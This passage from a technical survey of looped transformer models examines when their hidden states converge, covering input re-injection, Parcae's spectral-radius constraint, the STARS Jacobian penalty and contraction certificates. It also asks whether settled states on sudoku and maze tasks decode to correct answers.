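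Re-injecting the input, which Labovich calls recall, removes this conflict. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the sensitivity converges to

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

When the map 0.5z + x is applied repeatedly to its own state z with the input x held fixed, the state settles at z = 2x. This fixed point varies smoothly with x, and small changes to the starting state do not affect it.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tested re-injection in a language model with 60 million parameters. When they added the first transformer's proposal back at every refinement step, 99.7% of the words and word fragments in the test text converged within the step limit. When they used the proposal only as the starting state, 12.4% converged, and perplexity rose from 34.1 to 51.9.

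### Widening the range of stable weights

Re-injecting the input does not by itself make the third requirement easy to meet. Labovich compares two ways of re-injecting it into a transformer layer, which normally adds an update to the current state. External recall first mixes the state with the input, then adds the update to the mixture. Internal recall uses the mixture only to compute the update, then adds the update to the unmixed state.

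With one number as the state, let the mixture be gz + x, and let the layer's update be h times the mixture. The slopes of the two maps are then

- (1 + h)g for external recall,
- 1 + hg for internal recall.

With g = 0.5, external recall is stable for h between −3 and 1, and internal recall for h between −4 and 0. The ranges are equally wide, but a layer with a small update has h near 0, which is well inside the first range and at the edge of the second. Labovich also moved random pairs of g and h into the stable regions. For the narrowest spread of random pairs, one number was typically about 108 times as large as the other with internal recall, compared with 2.4 times with external recall. Internal recall therefore requires a more delicate balance between g and h.

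Outer normalisation, which rescales the state after the layer has added its update, widens the stable range. Many transformers normalise only inside the layer. If the unnormalised state has a root-mean-square size of 5, rescaling it to size 1 divides small changes by 5 or more, which shrinks the loop's Jacobian. In trained sudoku models with outer normalisation, the average spectral radius at the fixed points was between 0.89 and 0.96. When Labovich removed the normalisation's contribution at the same states, the average rose to between 4 and 2,130.

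### Chess, sudoku and prefix sums

Labovich trained looped transformers with one layer and about a million parameters on three tasks, and tested them on harder problems than they had seen in training:

- In prefix sums, the model receives a string of bits and reports, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings 512.
- In sudoku, the test puzzles required more backtracking from a standard solver than any training puzzle.
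- In chess, the model finds the best move. The training puzzles had ratings below 1600 and the test puzzles between 1600 and 2000.

The models ran for up to 30 steps in training and 500 in testing. An answer counted only if every part of it was correct. Labovich tried four kinds of normalisation and at least three learning rates, with ten random seeds each. The best average for each design on the hard problems, in per cent, was:

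| Task | No re-injection | Re-injection | Re-injection and outer normalisation | 15 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 17.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Sudoku | 8.5 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 0.2 |
| Prefix sums | 0.0 | 95.6 | 99.9 | – |

Each figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of several settings, chosen on the test problems themselves. Re-injection still helped on every task, and by more than this selection could easily explain. Compared with using 15 separate layers, looping made almost no difference in chess, which Labovich considers the least iterative of the three tasks, but it was essential in sudoku, even though the 15-layer models had about 12 to 18 million parameters.

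Prefix sums give the clearest evidence that a stable loop can run beyond its training depth. Each step in these models updated a position using only a window of five positions, so information needs more than a hundred steps to cross 512 bits. Without re-injection, one model solved 95% of new 32-bit strings but none of the 512-bit strings. Labovich's explanation is that a longer string gives the state more dimensions and therefore different fixed points, so what the model learned about the old ones does not carry over.

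Results at different learning rates show how narrow the stable range can be. In chess, a model with external recall and normalisation only inside the layer scored 34.7% on the hard puzzles at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 0% at 0.001. A version with gated outer normalisation did best at the higher rate, scoring 41.3%. Higher learning rates increased the magnitude of the matrix that multiplies the state in the mixture. Across all three tasks, no model with external recall and without outer normalisation solved any hard problem once that matrix's spectral radius exceeded 1.1.

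Settling did not ensure a good result. Labovich ran some of the sudoku models on five puzzles of training difficulty and recorded how often the hidden state converged:

| Normalisation | Re-injection | Learning rate | Puzzles on which the state settled | Accuracy on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outer | internal | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | 37.1% |
| inner | external | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
| outer | external | 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 16.2% |
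| outer | external | 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 2.4% |
| inner | internal | 0.001 | 0 of 5 | 1.6% |
| inner | external | 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |

The model in the last row settled to a fixed point on four puzzles, with an average spectral radius of 0.97, but solved no hard puzzles. A fixed point that attracts the state can still decode to a wrong answer, as a later section discusses. Labovich therefore calls the three requirements necessary but not sufficient.

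They may not be necessary, since the most accurate model, in the first row, settled on only two of the five puzzles. Models of this design solved about 58% of puzzles at training difficulty, so it may have settled on the puzzles it solved and failed to settle on the rest, but five puzzles are too few to tell.

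## What does a spectral-radius bound guarantee in a looped language model?

Forcing a transformer loop to be a contraction usually reduces accuracy, so designers of looped language models look for weaker conditions. *Parcae*, published in April 2026, bounds the spectral radius of one part of the loop and leaves the rest unconstrained. The bound prevents a common training failure, but it does not guarantee that the hidden state settles.

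### A linear part and a remainder

In this kind of model, the opening layers turn the text into an encoded input e. A middle block of layers then runs repeatedly on the hidden state h, and the closing layers turn the final state into predictions. On each pass, the block receives a mixture of the state and the input, Ah + Be, where A and B are matrices. Transformer layers add their updates to whatever they receive, so the block returns this mixture plus the sum of its updates:

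h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Be + R(h(t), e).

The formula is exact, and R contains attention and every other nonlinear operation. *Parcae* drops R and studies the remaining linear system, which converges to a single state if the spectral radius of A is below 1.

Earlier designs left this to chance. Some simply add the input to the state, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. Others train A as an unrestricted matrix. *Parcae* makes A diagonal, with entries

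Aᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ exp(aᵢ)),

where training can set aᵢ to any number and Δᵢ to any positive number. The formula comes from the differential equation dh/dt = −exp(a)h, whose solution shrinks by this factor in a time Δ. The exponent is always negative, so every entry lies strictly between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1, for example, a = 0 gives 0.37 and a = −2 gives 0.87. The spectral radius of A is its largest entry, so it stays below 1 throughout training.

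### What the constraint changed in training

The *Parcae* team trained three designs at five learning rates:

| Learning rate | Unrestricted A | Unrestricted A, state normalised in every layer | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | converged | converged | converged |
| 0.0004 | diverged | converged | converged |
| 0.0006 | diverged | diverged | converged |
| 0.0008 | diverged | diverged | converged |
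| 0.001 | diverged | diverged | converged |

With unrestricted A and no extra normalisation, the spectral radius of A reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the run that converged. This is only a correlation, since a run failing for another reason might also raise the spectral radius. But in a separate test, a 140-million-parameter model that diverged with unrestricted A trained successfully once A was constrained, with nothing else changed.

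Buehlmaier reproduced the failure in a tiny model. At the two highest of four learning rates, training pushed an unrestricted multiplier to 1.20 and 1.84. In the second case, the length of the state reached 9,570. The training loss stayed finite because the readout rescales the state before using it, so someone watching only the loss curve could miss the problem.

The resulting models are also good. *Parcae* reports these scores on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, for models trained on the same data:

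| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Parcae, eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 370 million | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 770 million | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 25.5 | 28.4 |

Most of this gain probably comes from looping itself, which the constraint makes practical. Running the middle third of the layers eight times requires more than three times as many layer passes as the ordinary transformer. When 140-million-parameter models were trained with the same amount of computation, however, looping scored slightly worse at the smallest budget (7.6 against 7.9) and better at the largest (16.2 against 15.0). Comparing the new design with the earlier looped one is a fairer measure of its benefit. At 100 million parameters, it reduced perplexity from 14.23 to 13.59.

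Running the loop for longer than in training brings little. The loss after T loops closely follows

L + Z exp(−zT/μ),

where μ is the average number of loops in training and L, Z and z are fitted constants. Loss therefore levels off near the training depth, and a model trained with twelve loops takes three times as many loops as one trained with four to remove the same share of its excess loss. A stable linear system also converges exponentially, but *Parcae* calls the connection "purely speculative". Buehlmaier adds that the loss may mix several rates of decay, and that the rate for the whole loop differs from the rate for A.

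### Bounded is not the same as settled

The hidden state follows the full map, including R. Near a fixed point, a disturbance therefore changes according to the Jacobian of the whole loop, which is A plus the Jacobian of R. A one-number loop shows how much R can matter:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) − 3 tanh(2h(t)).

The linear part has a spectral radius of 0.5. Starting from 1, the state goes through −2.39, 1.80, −2.09 and 1.95, and ends up alternating between about 2 and −2. The map has a fixed point at 0, but its slope there is 0.5 − 6 = −5.5, so the state moves away from it. The state can't grow without bound because the tanh term never exceeds 3 in size. The next state has size at most 0.5|h| + 3, which keeps |h| at 6 or below in the long run.

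Buehlmaier proves the same for a small variant of the Parcae loop. Every route through R passes through a normalisation layer, whose output has a limited length however large its input is. The length of R is therefore at most some constant M, which depends on the weights. If the largest entry of A is ρ, then

‖h(t+1)‖ ≤ ρ‖h(t)‖ + M,

so in the long run the length of the state is at most M/(1 − ρ). A step from any state in the ball of that radius lands in the ball again. Brouwer's theorem, from topology, says that a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point. It doesn't say that there is only one, that it is stable, or that the state ever gets there.

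The constraint on A is also not necessary for a stable fixed point. The controlled plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)) from an earlier section has a linear multiplier of 1.2, yet 0 is stable because the slope there is 0.2. However, the plant has no global bound, and states with magnitude above 5 diverge.

Damping can sometimes make a loop converge when it would otherwise oscillate around its fixed point. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* reports that its trained models oscillate on some inputs, and replaces each step f(h) with ηf(h) + (1 − η)h. This doesn't change the fixed points. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a fixed point has a real part below 1, a small enough η makes that point stable. In the tanh example, η = 0.2 changes the slope at 0 from −5.5 to −0.3, and a state that starts at 1 moves to 0.32, then −0.05, then 0.015. Damping can't stabilize a fixed point with an eigenvalue of 1.5,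 because the damped eigenvalue, 1.5η + (1 − η), is still above 1.

A proven bound on the state may also be too large to be useful. *Parcae*'s first run with 1.3 billion parameters looked stable for 150,000 training steps, but then its loss spiked and its state exploded, although the norm of A stayed low. *Parcae* traces the explosion to one of the opening layers, which had begun to produce a very large e. If A is 0.5 and B is 1, the linear system settles at 4 for an input of 2 and at 4,000 for an input of 2,000, and it is equally stable in both cases. Normalising e before it enters the loop fixed the run.

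In *Looped World Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use Parcae's parameterisation in a model that predicts how an environment changes, and describe its state transitions as "provably stable" over any number of time steps. But the constraint they cite covers only A. The state at one time step also feeds into the next step's calculation through a separate stack of layers, and the spectral radius of A doesn't describe that outer loop.

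Bounding the spectral radius of A does not rule out training failures unrelated to exploding states. Many looped models have an exit gate, which gives a probability of stopping after each pass. *Closing the Loop* describes runs in which the gate learned early on to stop after the first pass. Later passes then received no training signal, and the model trained as an ordinary transformer. The language-modelling loss looked normal throughout. The paper also notes that the first large run of another looped model stalled because its hidden states became the same for every token (a word or word fragment).

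### Measuring the whole loop

To look beyond the linear part, Buehlmaier computed the Jacobian of the full loop at fixed points of networks with random weights. Each network had 16 positions with 32 numbers per position, and every entry of A had the same value, the retained fraction. He tried ten sets of weights for each retained fraction. The last column below, calculated from the average radius, gives the number of passes needed to shrink a disturbance a thousandfold at the long-run rate.

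| Retained fraction | Average spectral radius | Margin below 1 | Networks that did not settle | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 1 of 10 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 1 of 10 | 63 |
| 0.70 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 2 of 10 | 127 |
| 0.90 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 2 of 10 | 262 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 2 of 10 | 572 |

All of these networks satisfied Parcae's constraint, but 10 to 20% had not settled after 20,000 passes. They might still settle with more passes. In the networks that did settle, the spectral radius was always below 1, so the fixed points were stable, but the operator norm was always above 1, so a disturbance could grow at first.

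The operator norm comes closer to 1 as the retained fraction ρ rises because normalisation shrinks small changes more when the state is larger. At a fixed point, the state has length ‖R‖/(1 − ρ), so as ρ approaches 1, the state grows and R becomes less sensitive to it. Buehlmaier found that the operator norm of R's Jacobian was about 2.5(1 − ρ). The resulting bound on one step, ρ + 2.5(1 − ρ), falls from 2.05 at ρ = 0.3 to 1.08 at ρ = 0.95, but it stays above 1 for every ρ below 1. It therefore never proves contraction and doesn't imply the stability he observed.

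The margin shrinks for a related reason. These networks use LayerNorm, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to all the numbers at one position. Such a disturbance therefore has no effect on R, and only A acts on it, multiplying it by exactly ρ at each step. This means the spectral radius of the whole loop is at least ρ, so the margin is at most 1 − ρ. The measured margins were smaller than 1 − ρ.

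A single entry of A close to 1 can be enough to slow the whole loop. With all 32 entries at 0.5, one network settled in 168 passes and had a margin of 0.099. When one entry was raised to 0.99, the margin fell to 0.009 and the network took 1,535 passes to settle. The operator norm was then 0.992, so the rule that this norm exceeds 1 holds only when all the entries are equal.

Wider networks did worse. With a retained fraction of 0.9 and 100 sets of weights at each width, Buehlmaier found:

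| Numbers per position | Average margin | Did not settle | Still converging at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.021 | 17% | 8% |
| 64 | 0.015 | 20% | 4% |
| 128 | 0.009 | 19% | 8% |
| 256 | 0.006 | 29% | 10% |

The margin clearly fell, but the rise from 17% to 29% is only slightly more than chance could produce with samples of this size.

These figures may not apply to real language models. The networks in both tables were untrained, and Buehlmaier trained no network with more than 32 numbers per position. He also used LayerNorm, where *Parcae* uses a variant that doesn't subtract the average, and left out the normalisation of e. Training may well improve stability. In one trained model, the spectral radius at the settled state fell from 0.84 to about 0.72, although he measured it on only two inputs. That model gave its correct answers before it settled, at states where the local spectral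 radius was 1.24 and 1.66.

### Larger trained models

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models on 256 school maths problems and measured how far each state was from the state after 128 passes. The 770-million-parameter Parcae model, Huginn and a version of Llama converted to a loop all settled quickly. Ouro, which doesn't re-inject its input, kept drifting. In the models that settled, the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point, though a few showed other long-run behaviour.

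After a looped block of four layers settles, the state still changes at each layer, but it repeats the same four values on every pass. A loop can therefore be at a fixed point when measured once per pass, even though the state cycles within the block.

Unconstrained models can also have a small linear part after training. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for A in three converted models. A common way of choosing random starting weights contributes to this, because it gives A a spectral radius of about 0.82 in a wide network. Blayney and colleagues also report 0.24 for Huginn, but Huginn normalises its state after every update, so the split into Ah + Be + R doesn't apply to it.

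They call a radius below 1 a necessary condition for convergence. That is true of the linear system without R, but as the controller example showed, the full loop can settle with a radius of 1 or more. The agreement between small radii and settled states is encouraging evidence about these models, but not a guarantee.

### Other matrices with the same bound

*Parcae* uses a diagonal matrix with positive entries because it is simple and takes little compute. Such a matrix can shrink each number in the state but can't rotate the state. Repeated shrinking at different rates makes most states point the same way. For example, with entries 0.9 and 0.5, the state (1, 1) becomes (0.35, 0.001) after ten passes.

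*Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) pairs up the coordinates, rotates each pair by a learned angle and scales the pair by a factor c between 0 and 1. The spectral radius is the largest c, so the linear part is as stable as before. Pairs in the same group share one value of c, which preserves the angles between vectors within that group.

Both versions were tested on tracking the combined effect of 128 successive rearrangements of five objects. When only certain rearrangements were allowed, the best rotating version got the final arrangement right 89% of the time after 32 loops, compared with 69% for the diagonal version. With all rearrangements allowed, the figures were 81% and 53%. Some ways of grouping the pairs did worse than the diagonal version, so the rotating version's figures partly reflect selecting the best of several groupings.

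Zemtsov and colleagues cite theorems that a system with only non-negative real eigenvalues can't express this kind of task, but the diagonal version often solved it. Those theorems concern linear recurrences, and here R can supply the rotation that A lacks. The linear part therefore determines neither what the loop can compute nor whether it settles.

### Penalising the full Jacobian

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) try to control the whole loop instead. Their method, STARS, adds a training-loss penalty based on an estimate of the spectral radius of the full Jacobian J.

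The estimate comes from power iteration, which starts with a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by J and rescales the result to length 1. The vector usually turns towards the direction that J stretches most in the long run, and the factor by which J changes its length at each step approaches the spectral radius. For the matrix [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] in the first section's table, starting from (0, 1), this factor is 1.12 at the first step and 0.66 at the fourth, and it approaches 0.5.

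STARS takes only one step because several steps sometimes produced abnormal gradients and took more computing time. With one step, the penalty as the algorithm is written is ‖Jv‖² for a random v. Averaged over all directions, this equals the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues reject penalties on the Frobenius norm as too restrictive, but their one-step penalty on average penalises the same quantity as the Jacobian penalty of Bai and colleagues in the previous section.

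The one-step estimate can be wrong in either direction. For the matrix above, the average of ‖Jv‖² is 0.75, so the estimated radius is 0.87 instead of 0.5. The estimate can also be too low. A matrix in 100 dimensions that multiplies one coordinate by 1.5 and sets the others to zero has a spectral radius of 1.5, so a fixed point with this Jacobian would be unstable. But the average of ‖Jv‖² is 0.0225, so the estimated radius is 0.15. A language model's state has far more dimensions, so a single unstable direction would barely affect the penalty.

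Even with an exact estimate of the spectral radius, the penalty would not prove stability, for the same reasons that Bai and colleagues' penalty does not. STARS also applies the penalty at the state the loop reaches after a random number of passes, and that state is usually not a fixed point.

It does help in practice. On four-digit addition, a small looped model trained with STARS stayed at 100% accuracy however many passes it ran, and its states converged. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

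| Passes | Original Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues' headline figures compare STARS with the original model. By eight passes, accuracy had fallen 8.26 percentage points from its peak with STARS and 20.47 points without it, and the STARS peak was 4.01 points higher. (The peaks, about 82.7% and 78.7%, occur at numbers of passes not in the table.) But the original model was not trained on the fine-tuning data, so a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data is a fairer comparison. STARS beats that model by 1.9 points at four passes and 14 points at eight. Scores at this level have a standard error of about 1.1 points, according to the GSM8K results in *Closing the Loop*, so the difference at four passes could be chance, but the difference at eight is too large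 for that.

STARS also trains with a random number of passes, which accounts for part of the improvement. Together the two changes double the compute needed for training. A heavier penalty doesn't fix the remaining decline, at least in the addition task, where raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.15 or 0.2 stopped the model from learning to add properly.

### What a certificate for the whole loop would need

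One could try to prove that the whole loop is a contraction in ordinary length by bounding how much each layer can stretch a change. The resulting bound for the loop would have to be below 1. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how far ordinary transformers are from this. A 145-million-parameter model with a proven bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the proven bound to 10²⁶⁴, although the true stretch is surely much smaller.

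A better measure of distance could help, as it did for the small matrix in the first section. This would require a single matrix P that satisfies that section's contraction condition for the Jacobian at every state in some ball that the loop can't leave. Banach's theorem would then guarantee convergence from anywhere in the ball. *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) uses a shared matrix of this kind to certify a small dynamical system that adjusts a transformer's computation. The certificate doesn't cover the loop through the transformer itself, which would require a bound on the transformer's sensitivity.

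The ball from Buehlmaier's proof is too large for a contraction certificate. When he shrank the state and the input together to make the normalisation layers highly sensitive, the local spectral radius reached 192. If the spectral radius exceeds 1 at even one state, no choice of P makes the loop contract there. His trained model passes through such states on the way to its fixed point, so a certificate would have to cover a smaller region around the fixed point, with a separate proof that the state reaches that region.

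In a language model with causal attention, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Buehlmaier proves that the eigenvalues of J then depend only on how each position affects itself, so the spectral radius does not measure amplification from one position to the next, which can build up over a long text. Suppose that at each pass every position keeps half of its own disturbance and adds all of its predecessor's. The spectral radius is 0.5, but if all of 100 positions start with a disturbance of 1, the last one has a disturbance of about 58 after ten passes. Contraction can still be proved by dividing the disturbance at position i by 4ⁱ, because the largest scaled disturbance then shrinks by at least a quarter per pass. But this proof guarantees only that a disturbance grows by at most a factor of 4⁹⁹ before it dies out. In Buehlmaier's networks, the influence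 between positions was fairly weak, and most of the temporary growth arose within single positions.

A more modest certificate would cover one text at a time. A program would run the loop until the state hardly moves, then bound the Jacobian throughout a small ball around that state. If the loop multiplies distances, as measured by P, by at most 0.9 throughout the ball, and the next step moves the state by r, a radius of 10r is large enough. The loop then maps the ball into itself, so the run must converge by Banach's theorem. Finding P is still a large problem, since for a text of 100 tokens with 2,048 numbers each, P would have about 21 billion separate entries. Each new text would need its own check, though with causal attention, adding words to the end of a text doesn't change the fixed point for the earlier words.

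## Does a settled hidden state hold the right answer?

A certificate for the whole loop would prove that the hidden state settles, but not that the answer is right. It would cover only the update, which maps one hidden state to the next, whereas correctness also depends on the readout and the task.

### Relabelling the answers

Suppose a looped model solves every sudoku and its hidden state always converges. Someone then changes the readout so that it prints 2 in place of 1, 3 in place of 2, and so on, with 1 in place of 9. The change comes after the last pass, so the trajectories, fixed points and Jacobians are the same, and any Lyapunov function is still valid. But every cell of every answer is now wrong. The printed grids still have no repeats in any row, column or box, because the digits were only renamed, but they contradict the clues.

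No argument from stability alone can therefore prove that a model is correct. Such an argument would apply equally to the original model and the relabelled one, which never give the same answer. A proof needs a further premise that connects the loop to the task. Either of these would do for a loop that converges:

- Every attractor the model can reach decodes to a correct answer.
- The function that falls along the trajectory measures the error in the task, and it stops falling only at correct answers.

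The square-root computation from the first section meets the second condition. Its error is e = x² − 2, which we can compute without knowing √2. After one step from any positive number, x is at least √2, and each later step replaces e with e²/(4x²), which is less than a quarter of e. So x cannot settle while e is positive.

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, work out what the first condition requires when a run stops slightly short of the fixed point z*. Suppose the loop shrinks distances by a factor L < 1 near z*, and one more pass would move the state by r, which they call the residual. By the stopping rule that follows from Banach's theorem, the state is then within r/(1 − L) of z*. Suppose also that z* decodes correctly with a margin γ, so that in every cell the right digit scores at least γ more than any other, and that these gaps change by at most G per unit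 of distance. The answer is then correct whenever

r < (1 − L)γ/G.

With L = 0.9, γ = 2 and G = 4, a residual below 0.05 is enough. But the derivation assumes that z* decodes correctly, which is in doubt. If z* decodes to a wrong answer, the same inequality guarantees that nearby states decode to that wrong answer too.

### Fixed points that decode to wrong answers

Trained models do have such fixed points. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped model with 27 million parameters that Guan Wang and colleagues published in 2025. HRM applies one module to a hidden state up to 16 times. After training on variants of 1,000 puzzles, it solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard sudokus.

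Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from pass to pass. On a single puzzle it usually doesn't. Ren and Liu found four kinds of trajectory:

- The model finds the solution within a few passes and stays there.
- The state hovers around one point for many passes, then suddenly jumps away and reaches the solution almost at once.
- The state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
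- The state converges to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer.

Ren and Liu call the last kind of end point a spurious fixed point. For one puzzle, they started the model from many hidden states on a plane containing both a correct and a misleading point. States closer to the correct point reached it in one or two passes, while those closer to the misleading point stayed near it for a long and variable number of passes, or forever.

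They describe both points as attractors, but a point that the model escapes can't strictly be one. HRM is deterministic, so a state inside the region of attraction of a stable fixed point never leaves it. If the state stays near a point for ten passes and then leaves, the point probably attracts in most directions and repels slowly in at least one.

Ren and Liu also looked for a quantity that HRM might be reducing. They counted conflicts, meaning the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box. The misleading point was a shallow local minimum of this count, and the count rose slightly on the way to the correct point before falling to zero.

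A nearly correct grid can be a local minimum of the conflict count. Swapping two digits that share a row and a box in a solved sudoku leaves the row and box valid but puts a duplicate in each of the two columns, so the count is 2. Changing one of the two cells back repairs its column but puts a duplicate in the row and another in the box, which raises the count to 3. The count reaches 0 only if both cells change. It therefore fails the second condition above, because a process that only lowers it can stop at a wrong grid. The count also ignores the clues, so the relabelled grids would score 0. Ren and Liu caution that it would be premature to say that HRM minimises this count.

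### Correct answers that do not last

HRM can also reach a correct answer and then change it. On Sudoku-Extreme, later passes don't change a solution once HRM has found it. But when Ren and Liu gave it solved grids with only one row or one cell blanked out, it often found the solution in the first passes and then changed it to a wrong answer. It kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time. On some grids with a single blank cell, it never gave a correct answer.

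HRM's training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point but does not enforce this. The training set contained only very hard puzzles, so the model had little training in keeping a nearly finished grid unchanged. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden cells filled in. This removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 59.9%.

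To get past the spurious fixed points, they ran the model several times per puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that its learned stopping rule had ended. They varied the runs in two ways. One was to rename the digits in the puzzle and reverse the renaming in the answer, which matters because HRM treats the digits as unrelated symbols and so follows a different trajectory. The other was to use ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, in per cent, was:

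| Runs on each puzzle | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Nine renamed copies | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Better training accounts for 4.9 points of the rise from 55.0% to 96.9%, and voting accounts for the other 37. Voting helps more when the model has also trained on easier puzzles, presumably because more runs then stay at a correct answer once they reach it. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. The sudden jumps fit this conclusion, but the benefit of voting is weak evidence for it, since extra attempts help any solver whose errors differ from run to run.

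The most common kind of failure depends on the task. On Maze-Hard, where the model must find a shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze, spurious fixed points were rare, and most failures came from answers that did not settle. Voting over saved versions of the model raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%.

### An answer that passes through

Buehlmaier found a model whose fixed point is stable but useless to its readout. The model sees one of 14 symbols, then a row of blanks, then a question mark, where it has to reproduce the symbol. Each position can read only itself and the position before it, so the symbol moves one place per pass and needs seven passes to cross six blanks. Training always used eight passes. With six blanks, accuracy depended on the number of passes as follows:

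| Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | chance (about 0.07) |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 12 or more | chance |

The state took roughly another 60 passes after the eighth to settle, and it had lost the answer long before then. Training had still made the settled state more stable than it was with random weights, as an earlier section described. Someone who measured only stability would have concluded that training had improved the loop's long-run behaviour.

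Training at a single fixed depth explains much of this. The training loss depended only on the state after eight passes, so the readout was never trained to work on any other state. The settled state may still contain the symbol in a form that this readout can't decode, and Buehlmaier notes that a separately trained readout might recover it. When he drew the number of passes at random from 7 to 16 during training, the model answered well across that range, but accuracy again dropped outside it, including at the fixed point. The model was tiny, with 32 numbers per position, and Buehlmaier does not claim that large models behave the same way.

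### Training the attractors to be correct

Huang and colleagues argue that a looped model generalises well when its attractors correspond to solutions, and they try to train for this. They modify Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM, by starting each training run from a random hidden state instead of a fixed one and adding a little random noise at every step. The same puzzle then has to lead to the same answer from many states, so training can find and penalise wrong attractors that a single trajectory would never have reached.

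To see which attractors a model had learned, they ran it from 512 random starting states on each of 256 sudokus. They distinguish four situations, which differ in whether more computation helps:

| Attractors for the puzzle | Effect of more steps | Effect of more starting states |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | none | none |
| Some correct, some wrong | helps only runs already heading for a correct one | large |
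| One correct, but few starts reach it | helps slow runs to settle | raises the chance of reaching it |
| One correct, and most starts reach it | refines the answer reliably | small |

If a correct attractor exists, trying more starting states makes the model much more likely to reach it. When only 5% of starts lead there, a single run fails 95% of the time, but 128 runs have a 99.9% chance of reaching it at least once. The program then has to recognise which run succeeded. A majority vote can fail because the other runs may agree on a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues instead choose the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps, which requires no knowledge of the rules of sudoku.

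The results, in per cent of puzzles solved completely, were:

| Model and computation | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, 16 steps | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| Random starting states in training | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| Noise at each step as well | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| The same model, 64 steps | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| 64 steps from each of 128 starts | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The 99.8% may be slightly high. Huang and colleagues report 97.9% on 2,048 of the same puzzles, chosen at random, with the same number of steps and starts, perhaps because they combined the runs differently. *Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) lists a peak of 98.7% for the method. All three figures are far above what one run of the original model achieves.

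Unlike Buehlmaier's model, this one keeps improving far beyond the maximum of 16 steps used in training. On the subset, a single run solved 84.3% of puzzles after 16 steps and 96.1% after 1,024. An answer that appeared only briefly in the hidden state would be lost by then.

Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique, which contains only mazes with a single shortest path, because most mazes in the original collection have several and the collection lists only one as correct. Training on the original collection penalises a model for settling on a valid path other than the listed one, and the models they trained on it did not improve reliably with more steps. Attractors can match the correct answers only if the training data define "correct" in the same way as the task.

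Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad go a step further with their attractor models, which define the answer as a fixed point and use a solver to find it. For puzzles they keep most of TRM's training procedure but replace its fixed number of updates with the solver. The scores, in per cent, depended heavily on size:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 |
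| Attractor model | 7 million | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| TRM | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attractor model | 27 million | 91.4 | 93.1 |

Solving for a fixed point worked very well at 27 million parameters, where TRM failed completely. At 7 million, it gave a wrong grid for almost half of the sudokus and did worse than TRM. A fixed point is therefore not necessarily a correct answer. The network must also learn to have fixed points that are correct solutions, which the smaller network often failed to do.

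### Descending a learned energy

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, took up the second of the two conditions, that the function which falls should measure the error. Their network computes a single number E(z; x), the energy of hidden state z for puzzle x, and the loop moves the state downhill:

z(t+1) = z(t) − α∇E(z(t); x).

If the step size α is small enough, E falls at every step until its gradient is zero, much as a Lyapunov function does. The method also adds noise and rescales the state, however, so E may not fall at every step in practice. Training is meant to give lower energy to states with better answers. After several runs on one puzzle, the program picks the answer with the lowest energy.

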